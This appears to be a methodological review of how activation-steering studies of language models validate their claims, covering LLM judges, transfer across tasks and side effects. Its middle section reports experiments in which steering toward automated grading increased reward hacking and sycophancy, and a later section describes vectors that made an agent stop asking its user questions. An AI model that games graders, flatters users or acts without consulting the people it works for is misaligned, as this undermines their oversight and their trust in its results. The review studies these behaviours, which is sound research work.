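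*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) had two of its authors review a judge's labels for 100 generated texts covering all five levels of fluency. They agreed with at least 78 percent of the labels at the extremes of the fluency scale, but with only 55 percent of those in the middle. They also agreed with 99 percent of the judge's "formal" labels, but with only 55 percent of its "informal" ones. With this judge, nearly half the apparent successes in steering toward informality may not sound informal to people. These agreement rates may be too high, because the annotators saw each label before deciding whether they agreed with it.

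### Random samples and what they leave open

A random sample is better because it contains easy and hard cases in the proportions the experiment produced. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) drew 1,200 texts at random from the output of several steering, prompting and retraining methods, and rated each from 0 to 2 without knowing which method had produced it. Weighted kappa between the judge's ratings and theirs was 0.779 for expressing the intended concept, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following the instruction.

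They also examined where people and the judge disagreed, which few such checks do. For instruction following, nearly half of the disagreements (176 of 371) were cases in which people gave 1 and the judge gave 2. Many of these texts answered a prompt such as "Explain a belief" by explaining what a belief is, which the judge accepted but people didn't. Because these errors run in one direction, scoring more texts won't average them out.

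Agreement between the judge and people also depends on how well defined the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) checked 432 randomly sampled texts and found rank correlations of 0.96 for the most narrowly specified concepts and 0.81 for the broadest. Humor is surely closer to the broad concepts than to the narrow ones.

*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark that later studies build on, has a judge score each text 0, 1 or 2 separately on the concept, the instruction and fluency. Its developers first tried a single combined score, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a steered model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments related to the concept.

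Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using the same three scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also combine the scores into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a fluent reply without the concept scores zero. Ranking methods this way assumes that the judge's errors are similar for all of them. A method that adds more surface markers than the others could rank higher without expressing the concept any better.

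Percent agreement can also be high because nearly every item in the sample is a success. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward reasoning strategies such as backtracking, or trying a second method to verify an answer. Three annotators compared 200 steered passages with unsteered ones and said whether the steered passage showed the strategy more explicitly. The judges agreed with the annotators 82 percent of the time, ranging from 75 to 85 percent by strategy.

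The judges rated this method successful in 76 percent of cases on one set of problems and 87 percent on another. If people and judges each rated about 80 percent of the sampled passages successful, their 82 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. The true kappa could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the 200 passages people rated successful.

The judges' prompt suggested counting how often the strategy appeared before and after steering, so the judges might have rewarded keywords alone. One of the comparison methods was a good control for this because it only made words associated with each strategy, such as "another" and "suppose", more likely. It succeeded in 41 and 49 percent of cases on the two sets of problems, far below the main method. In one example, the model wrote "another" but continued with the same approach. The judges were therefore responding to more than the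 keywords, though 41 percent is still high for a method that only promotes words.

A study of humor could use the same control by making exclamation marks and stock comic phrases more likely without a humor vector. If this raised the humor score as much as steering did, there would be little reason to think the vector did more than add such features.

### Steered and unsteered text, checked separately

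The most important problem for a steering claim is a judge that scores all the steered texts too high. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, and some statistics can't detect it. Jafari and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 50 texts with those of one annotator, a postgraduate student with English as a second language, and found an ICC(3,1) of about 0.70. This version of the ICC ignores any constant difference between two raters' scores, and a single value for all 50 texts can't show whether the judge rates steered and unsteered text by the same standard.

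The check in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) comes much closer to what is needed. The experiment steered a model that plays the part of a user, and scored its requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and the pacing of information. Thirty people rated 200 requests generated at four steering strengths, including zero, with six people per request. The paper then gives the mean for people and for the judge at each strength:

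| | No steering | Strength 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.23 | 3.77 | +1.54 |
| Judge | 1.63 | 3.39 | +1.76 |

The judge's scores were lower than people's by 0.60 points on unsteered requests and 0.38 on steered ones. Because the gap was smaller on steered requests, the judge's scores overstated the effect of steering by about 14 percent. This modest error can be measured because people rated both kinds of text. If they had rated only the steered requests, the judge's scores would have looked too low, with no sign that they exaggerated the improvement.

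These means combine all three qualities, so the error for one of them may be larger than the means show. The correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ratings was 0.80 overall, 0.80 for brevity, 0.75 for pacing, and only 0.44 for informality. People also agreed with one another least about informality. The informality result is probably a better guide to what to expect for humor than the brevity result, because brevity is close to something one could count.

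A correlation pooled over several conditions also depends on how well steering worked, just as agreement between raters depends on how much the texts differ. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), fifteen people rated the quality of analogies for 30 concepts, each in three conditions, without knowing which condition they were reading. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.66 overall, but at only 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, where steering had a weak effect and a reliable measure was most needed to tell whether it had worked at all. The paper attributes the lower correlation to smaller differences between that model's outputs.

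In that study, people's ratings of analogy quality correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's scores for analogy quality as with its scores for fluency or for following instructions. This discriminant evidence makes it less likely that the judge's scores just reflected how well the text was written. The same comparison, with enthusiasm in place of fluency, would be easy to add to most checks of humor scores.

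A validation study should report the overall correlation between human and judge ratings, as well as the mean human rating, the mean judge rating, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings at each steering strength.

### A vector for automated grading

In one 2026 experiment, the score and the quality of the answers moved in opposite directions. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that a script would verify its answer, and the other told it that a human would evaluate it. Adding the vector steers the model toward automated grading, and subtracting it steers the model toward human grading.

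The relevant test was School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with grading instructions. The experimenters estimated how well each answer would score under its task's instructions and tracked its general quality separately. Subtracting the vector improved the answers but lowered their scores, so an experimenter who tuned the vector to maximize the score would have steered toward worse answers.

This conclusion depends on the quality ratings, and the post doesn't say whether people or another model made them. A language model judged the replies to the personality questions and the post mentions no human raters, so a model may have judged quality as well. Steering toward a human grader also changed the style of the replies, and a judge that prefers warm writing could have mistaken the new tone for better answers. At high strengths, the steered model sometimes wrote warm, chatty prose about mathematics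 problems instead of committing to answers. It also became more sycophantic on three benchmarks, though the experimenters are less confident in those results.

Tests with fixed answers give mixed support for a real improvement. Moderate steering toward a human grader raised scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy on contest mathematics, and performance on coding tasks didn't differ significantly between the two directions.

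A reader who repeated the experiment, and posted the results as a comment, split the vector into two parts. One part contrasted machine with human graders, and the other contrasted grading for correctness with grading for overall quality. The table shows the replication's measure of reward hacking at a strength of 0.3:

| Vector | Toward the human or quality side | Toward the machine or correctness side |
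|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 5 | 32 |
| Machine or human grader only | 8 | 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 11 | 16 |
| Random vector | 17 | 14 |

The random vector made little difference, so a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to produce the effect. Most of the effect seems to come from who the grader is. The replication can't show whether the answers were better or only warmer. Finding out would require people to rate the answers without knowing how the model had been steered, and to rate warmth separately from quality.

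## Whether a steered trait shows up in other tasks

A person who has become funnier should be funnier in more than one setting. If a humor vector makes a model funnier, the model should also write better cartoon captions, even though researchers built the vector from answers to ordinary questions. Cronbach and Meehl applied this reasoning to coaching, and held that a coached pupil had really improved only if the pupil's schoolwork improved too.

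A second task is good evidence that steering changed the trait only if researchers didn't use that task to build the vector or to choose the layer and steering strength. Its scoring also shouldn't reward the same surface markers as the first task's. A vector that adds exclamation marks could raise a judge's humor scores for recipes, emails and wedding speeches, which would look like a general sense of humor. Human ratings of one-line captions are a better test, because exclamation marks rarely make a caption funnier.

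### A creativity vector built from stories

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for creativity. They had each model write two kinds of short story from each of 50 sets of three words. One prompt asked for a novel story and ruled out the obvious plot, such as filling up at a petrol station for "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The other asked for a straightforward, coherent story. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of story.

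To measure creativity, they used a "surprise" score. A program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares neighboring sentences. For a story of n sentences,

surprise = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance between sentence i and the sentence before it. The score is therefore twice the average jump in meaning. "Maya filled the tank. The moon resigned." would probably score higher than "Maya filled the tank. She drove home." But the formula can't distinguish a clever twist from a non sequitur.

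Glazer and colleagues computed a vector at every layer and kept the one that shifted surprise most strongly and consistently on a separate set of stories. That was layer 16 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Because they chose the layer by its surprise score, a higher surprise score is weak evidence of creativity. The increase was also small. The table compares it with accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with negative strengths steering away from creativity:

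| Steering strength | Llama surprise | Llama trivia | Qwen surprise | Qwen trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.039 | 54.2% | 0.058 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0.051 | 50.2% | 0.079 | 45.0% |
| +1.5 | 0.049 | 47.1% | 0.077 | 38.3% |
| +2 | 0.057 | 44.0% | 0.083 | 33.8% |

The paper describes surprise as rising consistently with steering strength, but at a strength of 1.5 it was below the unsteered level in both models. The main graph rescales each measure to fill the same range, which makes small changes look large. Steering away from creativity lowered the stories' surprise by about a quarter, while steering toward it raised surprise by at most 12 percent in Llama and 5 percent in Qwen.

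Glazer and colleagues then tried the vector on two tests that they had not used to build or tune it, the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task:

| Test | Model | Away from creativity | No steering | Toward creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | Llama | 16.24 | 19.29 | 28.57 |
| Alternative Uses | Qwen | 9.81 | 10.08 | 10.51 |
| Divergent Association | Llama | 70.60 | 74.65 | 74.36 |
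| Divergent Association | Qwen | 65.45 | 68.10 | 73.67 |

Each test improved clearly in only one of the two models. Some of the features that raise the surprise score also raise scores on these tests. Divergent Association measures the distance between words, so a vector chosen for moving sentences apart might move words apart for the same reason. For Alternative Uses, Glazer and colleagues followed Hou and colleagues' setup, in which GPT-4.1 is the judge. Hou and colleagues note that the task measures only how unconventional ideas are, not whether they are practical. A model that became more original but made less sense would therefore not lose points on either test.

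### More creative, more random or less obvious

At the highest steering strength, trivia accuracy fell by 6 points in Llama and 11 in Qwen. With 2,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 3 points. Glazer and colleagues conclude that creativity and hallucination share a mechanism inside the model. They also built a vector from correct and incorrect trivia answers. The direction toward incorrect answers was similar to the creativity vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

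Another possible explanation is that the vector made the models more erratic, though the trivia results are evidence against this. Random words and disconnected sentences would raise both distance scores, and erratic answers would lower trivia accuracy. But random damage should lower accuracy in either steering direction, and steering away from creativity raised it by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen. The models also always chose the most likely next token when answering trivia questions, so a vector that only evened out the probabilities, without changing their order, would have left the answers unchanged.

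A simpler explanation is that the vector may have captured the instruction to avoid the obvious story, which appeared only in the creative prompt. The correct answer to a trivia question is often the most obvious one, so a model steered away from obvious answers will be wrong more often, and one steered toward them will be right more often. Avoiding the obvious would also produce stranger uses for a brick and less closely related words. This would explain most of these results without any special link between creativity and hallucination, although it doesn't explain why Llama's Divergent Association score didn't rise.

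Avoiding the obvious is only the originality part of creativity, and the trivia vector gives another reason to doubt that the scores reflect anything more. Building that vector involved no requests for creative writing, but steering with it toward incorrect trivia answers raised Qwen's Alternative Uses score from 10.08 to 10.97, about twice the small gain from the creativity vector, and raised Llama's from 19.29 to 22.38.

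Questions with a popular wrong answer could help show whether steering makes a model avoid obvious answers or makes it erratic. The steered model should do better on these questions if it avoids obvious answers and worse if it is erratic.

Glazer and colleagues ran their most reassuring controls in a different experiment, where they ablated individual components of the models by replacing a component's output with its average. They checked that ablation left the text about as predictable to a language model as before (measured by perplexity), that trivia answers stayed the same length, and that 200 randomly chosen components had smaller effects. They report none of these checks for steering. They did confirm that the steering vector hardly changed when they used 40 sets of words instead of 50, and that it did not resemble a vector for positive sentiment. But they did not compare its effects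 with those of a random vector, and they report no human ratings of any steered story. The results therefore show that the vector changed scores on other tests, but not that it made either model more creative.

### A word-list vector that did not help with ideas

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) had people rate the output. They built a steering vector by contrasting the highest-scoring quarter of answers to the Divergent Association Task with the lowest-scoring quarter. Across six open models, steering with this vector brought scores on the same task to the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for prompting.

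Models then produced unusual uses for everyday objects and invented challenges for a game show. A total of 720 people rated the results of two methods without knowing which texts came from an unmodified model. Steering did not reliably improve the results on either task. The other method, which multiplies selected weights in the network by a constant, had done about as well as steering on the word test. Here it raised originality ratings by 0.36 standard deviations for uses and 0.40 for challenges, although the uses were less practical.

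Schapiro and colleagues attribute the difference to changing weights instead of activations, but the two methods also used different material. The weight method used pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", while the steering vector came from lists of words. The researchers had also tried a steering vector based on prompts, but dropped it because it did worse on the word test. Nobody knows whether that vector would have helped on the uses and challenges tasks. Choosing a vector by its score on one narrow test may discard the version most likely to work on other tasks.

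### Describing a trait and acting on it

A model can also describe itself as having a trait without acting on it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be agreeable, using persona prompts rather than activation steering. They then gave the models a personality questionnaire and a sycophancy test, in which a model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and either kept its answer or switched.

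Logistic regressions used a model's scores to predict whether it had received the agreeable persona. The main coefficients were 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52 (e^3.95) for agreeableness, but by only 1.03 for sycophancy. Across three ways of writing the persona, the coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. At least one of the sycophancy results was statistically significant, so the persona sometimes changed behavior, but far less than it changed self-description.

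Much of the same team later argued that the test had been too demanding, because even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific acts at more than 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead asked 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, about their intentions and attitudes toward particular tasks. When a model answered these questions and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between its answers and its behavior averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best broad traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

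When the models described themselves in one conversation and were tested in another, the correlation between self-description and behavior fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' sycophancy seems to have matched their self-descriptions mainly because those descriptions were in the same conversation. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation with behavior in any model that had lost it.

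Newer models show a similar gap between self-descriptions and decisions. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on short decision tasks, chosen because people's results on them correlated with the matching personality trait. Each model was given personas meant to score 4 or 2 on a five-point scale. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions missed these targets by more than self-descriptions did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by an average of 0.54 points in its decisions and 0.31 in its self-descriptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed by 0.56 and 0.19.

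People would miss those targets too, because their questionnaire and task scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.56 across the broad traits. Suppose a trait has an average of 3 and the same spread on both measures, and the two correlate at 0.47. Someone who scores 4 on the questionnaire would then be expected to score about 3.5 on the tasks, half a point below the target. Claude's and Gemini's decisions may therefore be about as consistent with their personas as people's decisions are with their personalities.

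### The same comparison with steering vectors

The most relevant test of steering concerns risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured risk-taking with two questionnaires and two games. In one game, players turn over cards for points until they choose to stop or hit a losing card. In the other, they pump up a balloon that may burst.

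They built vectors from several sources and compared each with random vectors in the same model. A vector passed if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations above the random vectors' average. The table counts passes across combinations of method, model and test:

| Source of the vector | Questionnaires | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality type | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
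| The model's own choices in a game | Median effect below the threshold | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Steering with vectors based on descriptions made models call themselves risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks, even when the steering was stronger. One of the methods for building these vectors follows the Persona Vectors pipeline, which is also the usual way to build a humor vector.

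Vectors based on instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on the games came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed those cues from the vectors, only 32 percent of the effect remained. Vectors based on a model's own choices worked extremely well in the game they came from but kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so a model steered to turn over more cards hardly pumped the balloon any more than before.

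Steering can stop working when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering shifted a model's answers to a multiple-choice personality test. After the experimenters added a description of an extroverted character to the prompt, steering had no observable effect at any strength. A vector that works when the prompt contains only the questions could therefore fail in a product whose system prompt already gives the model a character.

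### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their writing-style vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They also tested whether the vectors still worked when models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails.

On the original questions, the ten most effective styles in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect a whole response, and worst for unusual ones that matter only in certain places. Humor may be more like rhyme than bullet points, since a joke often depends on a few words at the end.

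Many vectors had less effect on the new tasks, especially on summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, which had been among the least effective, became much stronger.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to the change of task, because the judge also changed, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4o, and the scale went from 0–100 to −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues had also tuned each vector for high scores on the original questions, so some of those scores were probably high by luck and would have fallen on any new test. At least for format styles, counting headers or bullet points before and after the switch would avoid the change of judge and scale.

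### Why failed transfer is ambiguous

When a steered trait doesn't appear in a second task, the trait may be specific to the first task, or the second task may be a poor test of it. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers often can't tell whether a model failed to act on a trait or had little opportunity to show it.

People's traits can be narrow too. Baer argues that creativity is, and people who take risks with money don't necessarily take risks with their health. A vector that improved a model's stories but not the uses it lists for a brick could still have made it a more creative storyteller. Calling the model "more creative" would then be too broad, but not entirely false.

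The second task may also measure a different quality from the first. Hou and colleagues found that language models' surprise scores correlated at −0.25 with a measure of how much their code differed from known solutions. They classify both as measures of novelty, but the surprise score compares a sentence with the one before it, while the coding measure compares a program with other people's programs. If a vector raised surprise but not the novelty of code, that would be weak evidence about whether it had improved the stories.

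Even a valid test may be too weak to detect a real change. Suppose that steering raises a trait by δ standard deviations and that the second test correlates with the trait at r. If steering affects the test only through the trait, and the relationship is linear, the expected gain on the test is

gain = r × δ

If steering raises a trait by one standard deviation, a test that correlates 0.5 with the trait should show a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, and a test that correlates 0.2 should show a gain of 0.2. A researcher would need about 63 replies per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger gain at the usual significance level, and about 390 to detect the smaller one. This calculation assumes that correlations across people or texts hold for changes within one model, which they may not.

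A positive control, meaning a second intervention that should change the score on the new task, can narrow down the explanation. If the score changes, the task is capable of responding, and the problem is more likely to be the vector. In the risk-taking study, vectors derived from the models' own choices in each game had a large effect on that game, so unresponsive games can't explain why the description-based vectors failed. Given these large effects, the 7 percent transfer between the games also suggests that these models have no single setting for risk-taking that such vectors control. Schapiro and colleagues' weight method is a positive control for creativity, because it shows that people's ratings of uses and challenges could improve.

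The sycophancy test has a weaker control. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, and several became more sycophantic under conditions that had made them less sycophantic when the questionnaire was in the same conversation. For Qwen 235B, for example, the correlation between behavior in the two settings was −0.96. So the test can detect a change, but it may still be a poor measure of agreeableness, since a kind person can hold firm on a moral question.

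For humor, a researcher could have people rate cartoon captions written by the steered model, the unsteered model, and the unsteered model when instructed to be funny. If the instruction improved the captions but steering did not, the vector would be the likely problem. If neither improved them, the researcher could conclude little about the vector, because the model might be unable to write a funny caption or the raters might be unable to agree on which captions are funny.

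## Whether steering moves only the intended trait

A vector can work on new tasks and still change more than its target. Diallo and colleagues' anger vector made readers see more disgust as well, and Glazer and colleagues' creativity vector lowered trivia accuracy. To find out how specific steering is, a researcher can build vectors for several traits, steer with one at a time, and score every trait each time. The results form a table like this one, which shows invented changes in human ratings, in standard deviations:

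| Vector | Humor | Enthusiasm | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | **0.6** | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.5 | **1.0** | −0.4 |
| Formality | −0.3 | −0.4 | **0.8** |

The bold figures are the intended effects. The humor vector raised humor by 0.6 but enthusiasm by 0.9, and the enthusiasm vector raised humor by almost as much as the humor vector did. Both vectors may just make the model livelier, so the gain in humor alone doesn't show that the humor vector works as intended. This comparison applies Campbell and Fiske's idea of discriminant evidence to the effects of steering instead of to correlations between scores.

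Some side effects are expected. Funnier replies will probably be less formal, so a humor vector that didn't change formality would be a little suspicious. To interpret the table, a researcher needs some idea beforehand of which traits should change together.

### Five traits in an AI agent

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, filled in such a table without using a judge. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked as an agent on 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis. For up to five turns it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once in each of 35 steered conditions, for 1,800 runs in all, and scored them by counting:

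| Trait | What Yap counted |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the run contained no questions to the user |
| Tool use | Tool calls other than questions |
| Persistence | Turns taken |
| Risk-taking | Share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files |
| Deference | Whether the run contained any questions to the user |

The table below shows effects at a steering strength of 2 as Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages measured in standard deviations. It omits the deference scores, which are the autonomy scores with their signs reversed.

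| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Risk-taking | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | **0.62** | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | **0.40** | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | **−0.52** |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

None of the five steering vectors had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to change. The persistence and risk vectors moved autonomy by 1.29 but their own targets by only 0.52 and 0.40, and the persistence vector moved persistence in the wrong direction. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change whether the model acts alone or asks the user.

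The autonomy vector did make the model do more on its own. Questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per run, other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, and the share of runs with no tool calls fell from 38 to 30 percent.

The case is weaker for the persistence and risk vectors, because a run with no tool calls contains no questions and so counts as autonomous. Yap reports that these two vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Their identical effects of 1.29 also look like a ceiling. The effect would be 1.29 if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all 50 steered runs contained no questions, and a baseline of 27 also reproduces the other effects in the autonomy column. At a strength of 5, even the autonomy vector stopped every tool call, which would count as a perfect autonomy score although an agent that does nothing isn't usefully autonomous.

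Autonomy and deference are also defined as opposites, so their effects count as one result. Yap acknowledges this and relies on the tool-use and risk columns, which come from separate counts but aren't entirely independent. If a model with five turns stops asking questions, it has more turns for other tools, and code makes up a larger share of its calls.

A count can also go wrong by measuring the wrong behavior. Yap's prompts for deference describe following instructions literally and not challenging them, which might well lead an agent to ask fewer questions. Yap counts questions as a sign of deference, so the deference vector may have produced the intended trait and received a negative score (−0.52) for it. Similarly, running a harmless script counts as taking a risk. Counting avoids the biases of an automated judge, but researchers still have to show that the counted behavior reflects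 the trait.

The vectors did differ in which tools they promoted. With the autonomy vector, 48 percent of tool calls ran code, up from none without steering. The tool-use vector, at a strength of 3, produced web searches 88 percent of the time. So their shared effect on asking questions doesn't mean the five vectors were interchangeable.

### Predicting a trait without controlling it

Yap built each steering vector from the weights of a linear probe, which predicts a trait from a weighted sum of numbers describing the model's activations. Yap trained the probe to distinguish prompts written to bring out the trait from prompts written to suppress it.

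On new prompts, the probes for risk-taking and tool use were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792 (1 would be perfect prediction). Both came from the same layer, and their vectors were nearly at right angles, so the probes weren't detecting the same thing. Yet in Yap's tests, only the tool-use vector steered the model toward more action. It raised the number of tool calls other than questions by 0.39 standard deviations at a steering strength of 3, while the risk vector's best result was 0.00. Yap infers that the risk direction accompanies bold or cautious behavior without causing it.

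A simpler explanation is that the probes only had to predict which kind of prompt the model was given, not how it would behave. A model can represent that a prompt is about boldness without that information affecting its behavior. A humor probe could detect requests for jokes in the same way.

The two vectors also differ less clearly than Yap suggests. In the table of effects, the risk vector raises tool use by 0.26, which conflicts with a best result of 0.00. The tool-use vector raises it by 0.62 at the same strength, and with 50 runs per condition, chance could produce the gap between the two effects. But the general point doesn't depend on this example. Accurate prediction shows that the activations contain information about a trait, while only an intervention can show that changing those activations changes the trait.

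### Side effects that the vectors' angles don't reveal

Researchers would save a lot of work if they could tell from the vectors alone which traits would move together. The usual shortcut is to compare the vectors' directions by cosine similarity. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut on a much larger table, with 67 behaviors and three models. They steered for each behavior they could reliably control, about 50 per model, and had an automated judge score the replies for all 67.

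Between 33 and 50 percent of the possible side effects were statistically significant, and the median size of the significant ones was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. It can't explain all of the variation because it is the same in both directions, while the side effects can differ. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

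About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or terser. A humor vector could easily make replies more elaborate too, since a model that adds jokes usually writes more. Reply length alone accounted for at most 19 percent of the significant effects, so the pattern involves more than word count.

A judge that gives elaborate replies higher marks for many qualities could produce a pattern like this. Ong and colleagues found that the leading pattern in scores of unsteered replies explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation. This counts against that explanation, although unsteered replies may also differ less in elaboration than steered ones. The human check was weak, because one of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviors, and the results met the agreement standard for only four of them.

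Making steering vectors perpendicular doesn't stop them from changing other traits. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two models for the Big Five personality traits. On a five-point scale, Llama-3-8B scored 3.1 points higher on openness when steered toward openness than when steered away from it, but also 3.5 points lower on neuroticism. After they made all five vectors perpendicular, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0 points. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have formed one overall impression of each character, as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's data seem to have done with their classmates. But Yap's vectors were also nearly perpendicular (the highest cosine similarity was 0.086) and had similar effects on counted behavior, so a judge's impressions can't be the whole explanation.

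A side effect can also come from a real link between behaviors inside the model, in which case even a perfectly good vector would produce it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B whose fine-tuning had linked two behaviors. Steering this version toward one behavior also brought out the other, but steering the same model without that fine-tuning did not.

### Schwartz's circle of values

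For most traits, including humor, nobody has a detailed theory of which side effects to expect. Human values are an exception. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that they form a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next. The predicted similarity of two values is

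predicted similarity = cos(18° × steps between them)

For achievement, this gives:

| Compared with | Steps | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Power over other people | 1 | 0.95 |
| Security of society | 5 | 0 |
| Being dependable | 10 | −1 |

Steering toward achievement should therefore make a model favor power more and dependability less. If a vector only makes the model choose achievement-related answers, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

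For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues took 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. They built vectors with seven methods. Four derive a vector from the model's activations for the two kinds of answer, usually by averaging, as in the standard humor pipeline. The other three optimize the vector until the model's outputs favor the answers that express the value. For each method, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs of value vectors and correlated these similarities with the circle's predictions.

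| Method | Correlation with theory, base model | Correlation with theory, instruction-tuned | Accuracy gain, base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From activations* | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA (difference of means) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| *Optimized on outputs* | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
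| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| *No steering* | 0.22 | 0.13 | |

These results are for Qwen3.5-9B. The accuracy gain is the increase in how often the model chose the answer expressing the intended value. OPT and SphericalSteer had nearly the same gain, but only SphericalSteer's vectors were arranged much like the circle. Measuring only the intended value would have given no reason to prefer either one.

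On the other model, Llama 3.1-8B, three of the activation-based methods gained 18 to 20 points, while the optimized ones gained only 6 to 8. ODESteer is the fairest comparison with the optimized methods because it gained a similar amount, 6.6 points. Its vectors still correlated with the theory at 0.31, while the correlations for the optimized methods ranged from −0.05 to 0.11.

The contrast plausibly arises because a method that optimizes on outputs can use any direction that changes the answer, even one the model does not normally use to represent the value. Choosing a humor vector for its high trait score is a weaker form of the same optimization.

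The correlations with theory were lower in the instruction-tuned model for every method and for the unsteered activations. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning weakens the value structure a model learned from text. This matters because most steering studies, including those on humor, use instruction-tuned models.

### Do the neighboring values move?

The arrangement alone doesn't show how steering affects behavior, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Some vectors raise every value and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain. They then averaged the adjusted effects at each distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and scored how steadily these averages declined with distance, with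 1 meaning a perfectly steady decline.

On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the optimized methods 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, while the optimized methods scored below zero, so their effects tended to be larger on opposing values than on neighboring ones. The model only chose between two given answers, so a judge's preference for a particular style can't have produced this result.

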